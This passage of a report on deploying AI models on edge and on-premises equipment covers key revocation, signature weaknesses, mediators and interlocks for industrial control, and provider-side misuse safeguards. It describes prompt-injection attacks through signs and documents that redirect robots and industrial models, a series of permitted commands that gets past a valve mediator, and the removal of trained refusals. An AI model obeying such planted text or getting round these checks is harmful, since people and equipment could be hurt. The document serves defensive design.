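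Revocation is much harder. A revocation list is a signed list of keys, certificates or software versions that a machine should no longer accept. An offline machine has only the list last delivered to it, and if a new list names the machine itself, a dishonest owner will not deliver it. Revocation lists therefore help an honest site reject bad updates from others, but only an expiring lease can stop an uncooperative site. Each list should also have a version number and an expiry date, so that nobody can pass off an old one as current.

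The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security advises operators to have devices sign their logs, store them and send them when a connection is available. If each record also contains a hash of the previous one, a reader can detect records missing from the middle. An owner could still delete the most recent records, so the device should also keep a count of all records in protected hardware. The device also needs a rule for what to discard when storage is full. It could discard routine temperature readings before it discards records of updates and key releases.

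The Canadian guidance also recommends local protections that work when cloud security services are unavailable, such as isolating a device or switching it to a fail-safe mode. When a lease expires, the system should enter a similar planned state. At the hospital, radiologists would read the scans without AI assistance, and at the pumping station, a simple controller would keep the pumps within fixed limits. Staff should practise working this way before an outage.

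### Retired, lost and stolen devices

The fastest way to erase a large model is to delete its encryption key, a method called cryptographic erasure. If the disk holds only encrypted data, deleting a 32-byte key makes all of it unreadable, whereas overwriting 40 gigabytes takes time and may leave old copies in parts of flash storage that software cannot reach. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security recommends cryptographic erasure where the hardware supports it, and physical destruction of the storage in highly sensitive cases. It also advises organisations to verify and document the wipe and to cancel the device's credentials.

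Cryptographic erasure works only if no other copy of the key survives. A hospital that retires a server has to find any copies of the key in its backups, and the provider has to remove the server's processor from the broker's list of accepted machines. If the processor stays on the list, whoever buys the server second-hand might be able to request the key again.

For lost and stolen devices, the Canadian guidance calls for rapid remote wiping and immediate revocation of access. A thief can prevent the wipe by keeping the device offline. Disk encryption may not help much if the server unlocks its own disk at startup, because the thief can turn it on. A short lease is more useful, since the server will soon need a renewal that the broker can refuse. The hospital can also cancel the server's credentials for other systems without access to the server.

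Owners resell cars, and dismantlers sell parts from scrapped ones. The Berlin researchers recovered user data from a Tesla Autopilot computer, so a computer from a scrapped car could expose the former owner's data. Uptane recommends that mechanics report when they replace one of a car's computers, because the new computer's identity key might otherwise look like an attack. The carmaker could cancel the old computer's key at the same time.

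### Signature keys fixed in hardware

Many chips check the signature on their firmware every time they start. The public key for this check, or its hash, is in memory that nobody can rewrite, so neither an attacker nor the maker can replace it. If somebody finds a way to forge that type of signature, they can sign malicious firmware without stealing a key. An ordinary update may not fix this, because the check runs before any software the update can change.

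RSA, one of the most common signature methods, shows how such a scheme can weaken over time. Forging an RSA signature was supposed to be as hard as factoring a very large number, 1,024 bits long in older keys. In September 2026, researchers at the University of California San Diego and the French institute Inria published a way to forge signatures without factoring. For a 1,024-bit key, the attack took the equivalent of about 1,380 years on one processor core, compared with at least 500,000 years for factoring, according to Хакер's *Новая атака снижает стойкость RSA и не требует факторизации* (2026). The attacker first needs temporary access to a service that signs numbers without padding, the fixed extra data that normally guards against forgery. Ordinary padded signatures are not practical targets.

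That condition rules out most attackers, but perhaps not an insider at a company that signs updates. Tom's Hardware's *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography* lists code-signing systems and hardware security modules among the equipment that may allow unpadded signing. An employee would need to make billions of requests, which good monitoring should detect, but could then forge signatures elsewhere even though the key had never left the secure hardware. Companies that sign updates should turn off unpadded signing if their equipment offers it.

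In November, Google DeepMind's AI agents, working with researchers from the same two institutions, extended the attack to some padded signatures. *Устаревшее шифрование раскрыто за секунды* (2026), a Russian news report, says that padding stops helping if the attacker controls about half or more of the data block being signed. The agents also found a way to factor many 1024-bit keys together, with 30 times less computation for each additional key than earlier techniques required. A manufacturer that gave each product line its own 1024-bit key would therefore get less protection from using separate keys than it expected. Neither result threatens keys of 2,048 bits or more.

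On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are algorithms designed to resist both quantum and ordinary computers. Both companies plan to move their systems to those standards by the first half of 2027.

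A hospital or carmaker cannot tell from this statement whether its equipment is affected. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* notes in a timeline that two days earlier, Google and Mozilla had announced a move away from P-256, a widely used elliptic curve. Elliptic-curve signatures are common in device firmware, and Uptane's standard gives one based on P-256 as an example. Nobody has publicly confirmed that P-256 is among the weakened algorithms, so the sensible response is to find out which algorithms each device depends on and which devices can switch to others.

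### Making the cryptography replaceable

The US National Security Agency (NSA) gave similar advice to operators of national security systems on 2 December. The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026) quotes the agency's warning that the algorithms behind firmware signatures "may be difficult to update throughout a device’s operational lifetime". MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* lists the agency's requests, which include dealing with firmware signatures early, planning for hardware replacement, and buying systems with spare memory and processing power. Spare memory matters because a signature from ML-DSA-87, the post-quantum method the NSA requires, is 4,627 bytes, compared with 64 for a P-256 signature.

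A post-quantum key in every new chip is not enough, because the new algorithms may fail too. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that researchers using an AI model significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme that no production system used. In November, Anthropic also published a theoretical quantum attack on the mathematics behind ML-DSA. iTnews' *NSA says get off TLS 1.2 to start post-quantum migration* reports that independent reviewers found the attack falls far short of breaking the current standards. A device would be safer with two fixed keys whose signature methods rest on different mathematics, and a protected way to disable either one.

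Most of the change to a new signature method can happen by update if the maker starts in time. Uptane requires a new list of valid keys to have enough signatures from both the old keys and the new ones. Its guidance also lets a device accept a file when one signature uses a method the device does not yet support, as long as enough of the others are valid. A carmaker can therefore sign with both methods for a while, move the cars to the new one, and then stop them from accepting the old one. It has to finish before attackers can forge the old signatures, because they could then also send a car a false list of new keys, and the carmaker could no longer tell remotely which cars to trust. Any key fixed in the chip still has to be replaced or have a second key added beside it.

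Encryption needs the same attention. The NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. Someone who records a broker sending a model key could decrypt that key years later if the method protecting it fails. The model's weights may be worth little by then, but patients' scans need to stay private for a lifetime.

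US and British authorities aim to complete the move to post-quantum encryption by the start of 2031, according to WSOC-TV's *AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses*. A scanner bought in 2026 could easily still be in use then. Eurasia Review's *The NSA's Quantum Warning Should Change What The World Buys*, an opinion piece, argues that buyers of long-lived equipment should write the transition into the contract, with a price and a test, instead of accepting a general promise of compatibility. Before paying for twenty machines, a hospital could ask the seller to demonstrate on one of them that the signing algorithm can be changed.

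For equipment that cannot change, the NSA recommends isolating and monitoring it until the owner replaces it. A factory could put a newer gateway in front of its old controllers to check a modern signature on every update before passing it on. This would stop forged updates sent over the network, but not those installed by someone who connects to the controller by cable.

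## Limiting what the model can do

An approved model on a verified, fully patched machine can still do harm, because its behaviour depends on its inputs. A line in a supplier's document, a sign in front of a camera or a false sensor reading can lead it to request something dangerous, and the request goes out under the system's valid credentials. Microsoft advises customers to assume that prompt injection will happen and to place a mediator, software that can refuse the model's requests, between the model and the equipment. A mediator is good at stopping a single dangerous command, but it can let through a series of smaller commands that together cause an accident. Machinery that can hurt people therefore also needs protection that works without AI.

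### How documents and signs steer a model

A language model receives its operator's instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of input. It cannot reliably distinguish the operator's instructions from those that someone else has planted in a document. Attestation would not detect an attack that uses such planted instructions, because neither the software nor the weights have changed.

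*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) describes a physical test with a small robot car that had another vehicle parked in its way. A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, used the car's camera to decide whether to stop or proceed. Without a sign, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrongly chose to proceed 4% of the time. With a printed instruction to proceed, it did so 88% of the time when the sign was on the other vehicle and 93% when it stood to the side. InternVL, a smaller open model, wrongly chose to proceed 17% of the time without a sign, 54% with the sign on the vehicle and 42% with it to the side. In one case, GPT-4o's explanation mentioned a possible collision and then cited the sign as a reason to drive on.

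The researchers also simulated a drone making an emergency landing on one of two roofs, one clear and one strewn with debris. The drone always chose the clear roof until they put a sign on the other roof saying it was safe to land there. It then landed on the debris in 92% of runs.

These attackers had the advantage of knowing the system's instructions and tuning the wording and colours of their signs on the same models beforehand. They also attacked general-purpose models, not a carmaker's driving system. *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper* (Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues, 2026) reports less success with 20 fixed phrases on paper notes, used against models planning for a fruit-sorting robot arm. The notes redirected GPT-4o in 27% of trials, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in 29% and Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-32B in 5%. The models worked from still photographs, and no arm moved. Giving Gemini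 the full sorting rule raised the attack's success rate from 21% to 41%, so a more detailed instruction can make a model easier to redirect. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports higher success rates, of 70 to 98%, for signs in simulated environments.

An attack on one robot can also affect others. In *When Prompts Control Robots*, Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi (2026) planted text in one robot's observations in a simulated kitchen. The text affected the robot's teammates because a single call to GPT-4o-mini planned for all of them. Giving each robot a separate call reduced the harmful actions but did not eliminate them.

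In a factory, malicious instructions are probably more likely to arrive in a document than on a sign. Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026), in *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, hid instructions in the input for six industrial tasks, such as turning sensor logs and technicians' notes into work orders. The attack succeeded in 65% of 3,000 trials. Three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, small enough for many local machines, followed the instructions 84 to 90% of the time, compared with 56% for GPT-4o and 11% for a Claude Sonnet model. Instructions to change a fact worked best, succeeding in 45% of trials even against the Claude model. Such an instruction looks like an ordinary correction, so it is hard for a model to recognize as an attack. The study used artificial documents and no connected equipment, but a false work order could easily lead to a wrong valve setting.

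Most of these models are no longer new, and current ones may resist better. But a factory may keep a small model for years, so the older results are still relevant to edge AI.

Blocking all text would stop many of these attacks. Samarakoon and colleagues prevented every one by masking the writing in their images, but a robot with that defence cannot read labels, and a car has to obey real road signs. In *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested seven models and found that they either missed useful signs or followed harmful ones. Their defence, which separates perception from decision-making, kept over 95% of the helpful signals and cut the success rate of misleading ones to about 3%. That is a large improvement, but an attacker who makes 50 independent attempts, each with a 3% chance of success, still has about a 78% chance of succeeding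 at least once.

### From a proposal to a moving valve

Microsoft's rule for a mediated system is that "model output should recommend actions, not authorize them." Suppose a factory has a mixing tank that holds 5,000 litres (all the figures in this example are invented). Liquid enters through one valve and leaves through another, and each valve passes one litre a minute for every percentage point it is open. Both start at 40%, so the tank stays at 3,000 litres. The model reads the sensors, production orders and maintenance notes, and proposes valve settings. Each proposal goes through these steps:

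1. The model sends a request in a fixed format, such as "inlet valve, 45%". It has no password for the valve controller, so the request moves nothing by itself.
2. The mediator looks for the action on an allowlist, a list of the things the model may ask for.
3. It checks the requested value against fixed limits, including a limit on how far one command may move a valve.
4. It checks how recently the last command went through.
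5. It reads the state of the plant, here the volume in the tank, and applies any rules that depend on it.
6. It then does one of three things: issues a credential that allows this one change and expires within seconds, asks a person, or refuses. It records the request and the result in every case.

The table shows these checks applied to an ordinary request and to one prompted by a planted maintenance note that tells the model to flush the tank with the inlet 90% open.

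| Check | Rule | Inlet from 40% to 45% | Inlet from 40% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowlist | Inlet and outlet valves only | Pass | Pass |
| Value | 20 to 60% open | Pass | Fail |
| Step | At most 5 points per command | Pass | Fail |
| Rate | One command every 10 minutes | Pass | Pass |
| Plant state | Above 4,500 litres, no command that raises the level | Pass | Pass |
| Result | | Credential for one change | Refused |

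The mediator never reads the note, so the note's wording cannot affect its decisions. *ActGov* (2026) describes a similar design for AI agents in general, in which software reduces each proposed action to a short record and compares that record with the policy, without evaluating the agent's whole history.

Some actions need a person's approval even when their values look normal. Opening the tank's drain would waste the batch, so the mediator would send that request to the shift supervisor. Microsoft calls for independent approval, an interlock or fail-safe behaviour for any action with serious or irreversible consequences.

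*Narrow and Deep* (2026) describes a comparable design in a real plant, where an AI assistant adjusts an air-handling system of the kind used in industrial dry rooms. All of the assistant's changes go through a single path, which limits the value, the size of each step, and the hourly and cumulative change, and enforces a wait between changes.

A mediator is useless if a command can reach the equipment by another path. Factory valves and motors usually take orders from programmable logic controllers (PLCs), which are small industrial computers. *PLCBench* (2026) tested AI agents that attack PLCs in a laboratory. Agents read a controller's data in 142 attempts, and in 141 of those the controller also accepted a change from the agent. *PLCBench* deliberately left these controllers writable, so the figure does not apply to factories in general. A factory should still set its controllers to accept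 changes only from the mediator and from authorised staff.

### Eight permitted commands and an overflow

Suppose the planted note is subtler and says that the level sensor reads too high, so the tank needs to be filled gradually. The model then alternates between opening the inlet and closing the outlet, five points at a time.

| Minute | Command | Net inflow afterwards (litres per minute) | Volume when the command arrives (litres) |
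|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Inlet to 45% | 5 | 3,000 |
| 10 | Outlet to 35% | 10 | 3,050 |
| 20 | Inlet to 50% | 15 | 3,150 |
| 30 | Outlet to 30% | 20 | 3,300 |
| 40 | Inlet to 55% | 25 | 3,500 |
| 50 | Outlet to 25% | 30 | 3,750 |
| 60 | Inlet to 60% | 35 | 4,050 |
| 70 | Outlet to 20% | 40 | 4,400 |

All eight commands pass every check. The last one arrives when the tank holds 4,400 litres, just below the level at which the mediator would have blocked it. No further command follows, and the tank overflows at minute 85.

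If the mediator limited total movement to 15 points in any hour, the same pattern would still overflow the tank at about minute 107. Limiting the difference between the two valves works better. If the inlet could never be more than 10 points wider open than the outlet, the tank would take nearly three and a half hours to overflow, which gives the staff time to notice.

The mediator could also predict the volume 30 minutes ahead. It would then refuse the seventh command, because 4,050 + 30 × 35 = 5,100 litres. But refusing that command leaves the valves where the sixth one put them, so the tank keeps gaining 30 litres a minute and overflows about 32 minutes later. To prevent the overflow, something has to reverse the earlier commands.

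*Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026) found a similar weakness in a much more realistic simulation. A language model set targets for a distillation column every five minutes. Before each change, a rule-based gate ran a copy of the simulated column 30 minutes ahead and checked nine limits. If a proposal failed, the gate kept the last accepted target. The gate corrected 318 actively harmful proposals in the main test. However, it checked each proposal separately, so it caught only the later steps of a drift away from the product specification. It kept the error small but did not bring the column back to its target.

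### Rules compared with a second AI

Instead of writing rules, a factory could ask a second AI model to review the first one's proposals. *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) compared these approaches on a simulated chemical plant with 20 sets of equipment faults, such as failed pumps and lost cooling. Without any AI, the plant stopped in 18 of the 20 cases. With three of the four language models tested, each with some form of checking, it stopped in between 5 and 8.

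The smallest model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, benefited most from rules. It had 13 stops when only the command format was checked, 7 with deterministic checks, and 15 when the model judged its own proposals. A small model that misunderstands a fault will probably misunderstand it again when it reviews its answer, and small models are the ones that fit on edge devices.

The deterministic checks in this study also required the model to cite sensor readings or alarms as evidence, and its own diagnosis did not count. That rule might have caught the note about the level sensor, since no instrument reading would have supported it. However, Vyas and Mercangöz tested accidental faults, not attacks. In four of the 20 cases, no single action available to the model could have saved the plant, however good the checks were.

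### Interlocks and simple controllers

Engineers used interlocks to limit complex and unreliable controllers long before language models existed. An interlock forces equipment into a safe state when a physical condition occurs. In the tank, a float switch at 4,800 litres could cut power to the inlet valve, and a spring would then close it. During the eight-command sequence, the switch would act at minute 80, and the tank would begin to drain. The factory might lose the batch, but nothing would spill. An emergency stop does the same when a person presses a button. Neither device takes instructions from the model or the mediator, so prompt injection cannot change what either device does.

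An interlock may not work if the equipment it controls is faulty. Vyas and Mercangöz's simulated plant had 11 interlocks that the AI could not alter or bypass. An interlock could signal a vent to open, but if a fault had restricted the vent, this did not restore the flow. A real factory should therefore test the vent's valve as well as the switch that triggers it.

Interlocks usually stop production. Switching to a simpler controller before the interlock acts is less disruptive. This approach belongs to a tradition known as Simplex or runtime assurance, in which a simple trusted mechanism surrounds a complex untrusted one. Rosenthal traces the gate described above to the same tradition. For the tank, the simple controller could be a few lines of logic that compare the volume with 3,000 litres and adjust the inlet. An engineer can check that logic completely, which is not possible for a model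 with billions of weights.

The simple controller has to take over while it can still recover. If it took over at 4,500 litres and the valves needed two minutes to move, the tank would gain at most another 80 litres. If the valves needed half an hour, the controller would have to take over much earlier.

The conventional controller may be better for routine work. In Rosenthal's simulation, the language model did well at moving the column to unusual targets, but when it had to hold the column steady against disturbances, its accumulated error was about ten times that of a standard industrial controller. A factory could reasonably use the model only when plans change and the conventional controller the rest of the time.

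### What the security agencies ask for

The main international guidance is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which is voluntary. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published it in December 2025 with eight partner agencies from seven countries, including the United States. Operational technology (OT) means computers that monitor or control physical equipment.

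It says most firmly that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. It also recommends that operators limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, and define thresholds at which the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control. By that standard, the model in the tank example should probably advise an operator instead of moving valves by itself.

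Other requests concern how the system is built and bought. Operators should first ask whether an established technology would do the job. They should prefer designs that send data out of the control network to the AI, so that the AI has no standing connection into that network. Logs should identify the AI separately from people and other machines, and contracts should let the operator switch AI features off.

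The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, one of the partners, gives more concrete advice about hardware in its own July 2026 guidance. It says operators should find every point where AI affects physical equipment, work out the worst result of a failure there, and confirm that there is a safe fallback that doesn't depend on the AI. If there isn't, they should add one, such as an emergency stop or a spring-return valve. Every autonomous or safety-relevant system should have an override or kill switch that works independently of the AI, and staff should test it regularly.

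The Canadian guidance also has an exercise that suits a small firm. The firm picks one device and writes down which decisions the device makes alone, which inputs influence them, what happens if the device fails or an attacker takes it over, and what the fallback is. For the tank, the list of inputs would include the maintenance notes, which an engineer might not otherwise think of as a way to control a valve.

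### Who writes the rules

A mediator's effectiveness depends on its policy, and no single party knows enough to write that policy alone. The integrator knows how far and how fast the valves can move, while the customer knows the product and the building. The model provider may not even know the tank exists. The customer's process engineer should probably own the policy, and the integrator should supply the equipment limits.

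Bad limits can cause problems even without an attacker. In Rosenthal's main test, 534 of the gate's 590 interventions occurred because the column's normal operating target lay exactly on a safety limit, so the gate blocked a well-behaved system as well as a faulty one. *ActGov* uses formally verified policies, but a mathematical proof about the rules cannot establish whether 4,500 litres is the right limit for a particular tank.

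The policy file also needs protection from tampering. An attacker who can raise the upper limit from 60% to 100% no longer needs to be subtle in misleading the model. The controls for approving a new model, which require a second person to sign each change, would work for the policy file too.

### Whether the mediator knows what is happening

The mediator relies on sensors, which can be wrong. One fault in Vyas and Mercangöz's simulation makes a pressure gauge read 1.2 bar too low. The reactor normally runs at 3.0 bar, so a controller that held the gauge at 3.0 would push the real pressure towards 4.2, past the 4.0 bar at which the protective system opens the vents. A mediator using the same gauge would not detect the error. The simulated interlocks use the true pressure, but a real factory would need a separate sensor to approximate it.

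A working sensor can still be unsuited to a plant's conditions. The operators of the plant in *Narrow and Deep* prefer dew-point sensors because relative humidity sensors are unreliable below about 5% humidity, where the plant mostly runs. A policy writer who didn't know this could easily have chosen relative humidity sensors.

Prediction adds another source of error. *From Detection to Action* (2026) checks an AI's recovery plans against interlocks, operating limits and the plant's dynamics before anyone carries them out. This check depends on how closely the simulation matches the plant. In *OperAItor*, the simulation used for prediction was a perfect copy of the simulated plant, including its faults. No factory has a perfect simulation of its plant, so prediction will probably work less well in practice.

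### Approval fatigue and speed

A supervisor who had to approve every command would soon do so without reading. At one command every 10 minutes per tank, a factory with 20 such tanks would produce 2,880 requests a day, or one every 30 seconds. A radiologist who had to approve every report drafted by a hospital's model would face the same problem. CISA warns that AI may also raise false alarms, which would distract operators and add to their mental load, and that people who rely heavily on AI can lose the skill to run the plant by hand. The mediator should therefore request human approval for rare and serious actions and settle routine ones by rule.

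Other actions happen too fast for anyone to approve. A car at 100 kilometres an hour covers about 56 metres in two seconds, roughly the time a driver might need to read and accept a proposed manoeuvre. People can choose the destination and set the limits in advance, but software has to check each movement. Blocking a command is also less safe in a car. A tank can usually go a few minutes without a new command, but a car keeps going straight if its mediator blocks a steering command. The mediator therefore needs a safe alternative ready, such as slowing the car down in its lane.

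The tests described here provide little evidence about speed. Vyas and Mercangöz stopped the simulated clock while the model and its checker worked, so a slow decision did no damage.

### A customer that switches the mediator off

The customer can disable the mediator on its own equipment, widen the mediator's limits or connect the model directly to the controllers. This may be understandable, because a mediator that keeps blocking good commands reduces production, and a manager under pressure may see it as the problem to fix.

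Attestation can show an outsider that the approved mediator is running, but not that every command goes through it. The model provider can do little to stop a technician from running a second cable to the controller, or from reading the model's suggestion off a screen and typing it in by hand after the mediator has refused it.

The customer has more reason to keep this control than to protect the provider's weights, because its own staff work next to the machines. The greater danger is probably that one shift or one manager, acting alone, will weaken or disable it. A company can reduce this danger by letting only an engineer outside the production team change the policy, and by alerting someone else whenever the mediator stops. The float switch should keep working when the mediator is off, and no setting in the AI system should be able to disable it.

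## What the model provider can no longer see or stop

A provider that runs a model in its own cloud can watch for misuse, suspend an account or withdraw the model from everyone. Most of these safeguards are programs and records on the provider's servers, so a customer that receives only the weights does not get them. Which safeguards remain depends mainly on who operates the system. A cloud company that runs sealed equipment in a customer's building can keep most of them running, while a customer that runs its own copy can omit them all.

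The loss matters much more for general models than for narrow ones. A model that only reads scans is of little use to a criminal, and its provider mostly worries that someone will copy it. But a hospital may want a general language model to draft letters and summarise records, and a strong one can also help someone break into computer systems. The disputes of 2026 were mostly about these general models.

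### The safeguards around a cloud model

Some of the protection is in the weights, because training teaches a model to refuse certain requests. Cloud providers add protections outside the model, such as misuse classifiers, which are separate models that check prompts and answers for signs of abuse, such as an attempt to write malicious software. Providers also keep logs. OpenAI's may include prompts, responses and classifier results, and are kept for up to 30 days by default. A customer needs OpenAI's approval to keep its content out of them.

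Account checks help a provider find the person responsible for a violation. Anthropic suggests that companies building on Claude give each of their users an ID. If a company passes on the ID in hashed form, Anthropic can trace a violation to one user without learning the user's name. Anthropic can also suspend a company that breaks its rules.

Logs are useful because some misuse shows only across several conversations. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic's Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* gives the example of someone who asks about weaknesses in a company's software and, in a later conversation, about remote access or what security tools can detect. An ordinary administrator could ask either question alone.

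| Safeguard | Provider's cloud | Cloud company's equipment on the customer's site | Copy run by the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Work, though attackers sometimes get past them | Same | Customer can remove them if it can alter the weights |
| Misuse classifiers | Provider runs and updates them | Cloud company can run them on site | Run only if the customer installs them |
| Account checks | Provider can trace and suspend users | Provider knows the organisation, customer knows the users | Customer only |
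| Logs | Provider can compare activity across accounts | Can stay on site, under automated review | Customer decides whether to keep any |
| Withdrawal | Within about a day, for everyone | Probably fast while the management link works | When a lease expires; impossible for published weights |

An attacker also gets more attempts when the provider can't monitor the model. Suppose a trick for getting past a model's refusals works once in 1,000 tries, and the provider suspends an account after 20 suspicious requests. The attacker then has about a 2% chance of success per account. On an unmonitored machine, 3,000 tries would give about a 95% chance. The figures are invented, but the difference would be large for any trick that rarely works.

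A provider can keep part of this protection on a customer's machine by building the classifier into the software package that runs inside the TEE. The key broker would then refuse any machine whose package lacked the classifier, and the customer would have to break the TEE to remove it. The classifier would still process only one customer's traffic, and at a site without a connection it would become outdated as attackers found new methods. On a small device it would also compete with the model for memory.

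Customers can lose something here too, because no provider watches an open Ollama server for strange requests.

### Removing a model's refusals

Microsoft and NVIDIA warned in their October 2026 paper that once other organisations hold a model's weights, safeguards run by the provider "are no longer universally enforceable". Help Net Security reports that those organisations can also alter or remove the model's trained safety behaviour. A responsible customer can still install its own filters, but the provider can't make every customer do so.

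People now commonly alter model weights to remove refusals. Hugging Face hosts thousands of these "abliterated" models, and the BadEngram attack needed to change only a tiny part of a model. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on models with published weights, concludes that fine-tuning can get around built-in safeguards and that nobody can recall the weights after release. This evidence doesn't show how much harm the altered models do. Many of the people who download them probably just want a model that refuses fewer harmless questions.

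A customer can also weaken the model's refusals by accident. Microsoft and NVIDIA's warning about compression covers fine-tuning a model or merging it with another, too. A hospital that fine-tuned its model on local terminology might not notice the weaker refusals until somebody asked for something dangerous.

If the weights stay encrypted inside a TEE, the customer cannot edit them and can only try a jailbreak, wording a request so that the model answers when it should refuse. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic says it suspects that no provider can yet prevent every jailbreak. For its Fable 5 model, it aimed to make jailbreaks narrow or expensive, and to monitor usage so that it could quickly shut down any that worked. On a machine that the customer runs, the customer would have to do that monitoring.

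### Who owns, operates and watches

Companies already offer several arrangements between a pure cloud service and a copy of the model that the customer runs alone. The entries marked "probably" are inferences from how each service works.

| Arrangement | Who supplies the hardware | Who operates it | Who holds the keys to the weights | Who sees usage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's defence agreement | Cloud only | OpenAI runs the safeguards | Probably not the customer | OpenAI's classifiers and cleared staff |
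| Gemini on Google's connected system | Google's accounts differ | Google manages the software | Probably not the customer | Customer can log every request |
| Gemini on Google's air-gapped system | Google | Varies | Keys must work on site without a connection | Customer; Google has no live view |
| Gemini through Cirrascale | Cirrascale | Cirrascale maintains it | Not stated | Not stated |
| Claude and OpenAI models in AWS AI Factories | AWS | AWS | Probably not the customer | Customer, plus automated checks on site for Claude |
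| Published weights | Customer | Customer | No keys needed | Customer |

OpenAI set the strictest terms when it agreed to supply the US Department of War (the name the Defense Department now uses). OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published on 28 February and updated on 2 March, describes a cloud-only deployment in which OpenAI runs and updates the classifiers, keeps security-cleared employees involved, and does not put its models on edge devices, where they might be used in autonomous weapons. OpenAI says this lets it check for itself that the department respects the agreed limits, which also rule out domestic mass surveillance. OpenAI could end the contract if the department broke it.

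OpenAI argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model at the edge. This is convincing for a drone that must keep working after its radio link fails, but a weapon with a reliable connection could in principle use a model in the cloud. In that case, the real protection is OpenAI's ability to see the requests and cut them off. The department has reason to be uneasy about this arrangement, because a supplier that can update the classifiers can change what the system refuses in the middle of an operation.

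Google gives up more control. *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud* (Sambi, 2026) describes two ways to run Gemini models on a customer's site. One is fully disconnected and uses hardware that Google supplies. The other stays connected and runs Google-managed software on the customer's own hardware. However, Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation* refers to "dedicated Google-managed hardware" for Gemini. The difference matters because a customer can more easily open a server it owns. To protect the weights, Google points developers to confidential virtual machines and Intel SGX attestation, but the memory interposers described earlier can defeat them.

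Google cannot see live usage of the disconnected version and says it cannot shut the system down remotely. This suits factories. Samsung SDS, Samsung's IT arm, told Google that it uses local Gemini models to analyse equipment data for maintenance and quality control. Cirrascale, a US cloud company, sells Gemini in both connected and disconnected forms. In *Private AI Just Got a Lot More Powerful*, LaPan (2026) promises that Cirrascale will configure and support the equipment, but does not say who holds the keys or who can see usage. A hospital should ask about both before signing a contract.

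On 2 December 2026, Amazon announced in *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* that customers could run Claude inside their own data centres through AWS AI Factories. ENTER.CO's *Claude en centros de datos* reports that OpenAI's models are coming to the same service, with availability depending on geography. Customers reach the model through the same interface as in Amazon's public cloud, without downloading it. Wheatley (2026), in *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments*, adds that Fable, the most capable Claude model on offer there, is available only in some regions.

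The AWS arrangement keeps some of the provider's safeguards even though the model runs on the customer's premises. Gigazine's *AWSがAnthropicやOpenAIのAIモデルをオンプレミスで提供開始* describes a diagram from Anthropic in which the model, the automated safety checks and any retained data stay in the customer's building. Management and software updates go through an AWS region outside it, so AWS can still change the software and could probably withdraw the model.

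Amazon says its Nitro v7 hardware gives operators no access to the AI chips, so that neither AWS nor the model provider can read prompts or answers. Infobae's *AWS permitirá ejecutar Claude dentro de los centros de datos* (2026) cites a TechCrunch report that Nitro v7 was one reason Anthropic let Claude run outside its usual environments. These are the companies' own descriptions. Because Nitro is Amazon's own design, the published attacks on Intel and AMD memory encryption do not establish whether a customer with physical access could defeat it.

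OpenAI's place in the AWS offer is consistent with its defence agreement, because the February terms covered one customer and an AI Factory is more like a small cloud region than a computer in a drone.

### The dispute over Anthropic's data retention

The most heated argument of 2026 about provider-side monitoring concerned cloud customers. Many had used zero data retention, under which the provider discards prompts and answers after processing them. In June Anthropic ended that option for its strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and began keeping the data for 30 days. Anthropic predicted in its risk report that the change would be "unpopular with customers".

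Customers have objected on privacy grounds. A large US utility cancelled a planned test of Fable because Anthropic would not promise permanent zero data retention, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns*, which summarises reporting by The Information. Nvidia used its own AI instead of Fable for sensitive work. The drug company Novo Nordisk bars proprietary data from Claude, and the arms maker Northrop Grumman runs open models on air-gapped servers. The telecoms company C Spire has contracts that forbid OpenAI and Anthropic to train on its data, but complains that neither clearly explains what usage data it collects.

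Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* gives the company's reasons for retaining data. Sophisticated misuse can spread across many sessions and accounts, so checking each exchange and deleting it immediately misses the pattern. Some attackers also use stolen customer credentials, and their requests look normal individually. These reasons support keeping data for some time, but Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) points out that Anthropic has not argued that detection requires exactly 30 days. Anthropic says it has never trained on business customers' data without permission.

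OpenAI was the first to respond, on 19 August, when its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) introduced Private Safety Processing. Automated systems look for patterns across interactions while the content stays on infrastructure the customer controls. Another option stores the content with OpenAI, encrypted with the customer's keys. When the system finds a problem, OpenAI receives only the category and severity of the alert. The customer gets the full alert and can share more, for instance in an appeal. Images that may show child sexual abuse are an exception, because US law requires providers to report such material.

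Anthropic followed on 1 September with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets customers store the logs in their own cloud accounts, encrypted with their own keys, while Anthropic's software analyses them. Anthropic planned to introduce it in phases from the autumn, and offered eligible customers zero retention on Fable 5 and 5.1 until it reached them.

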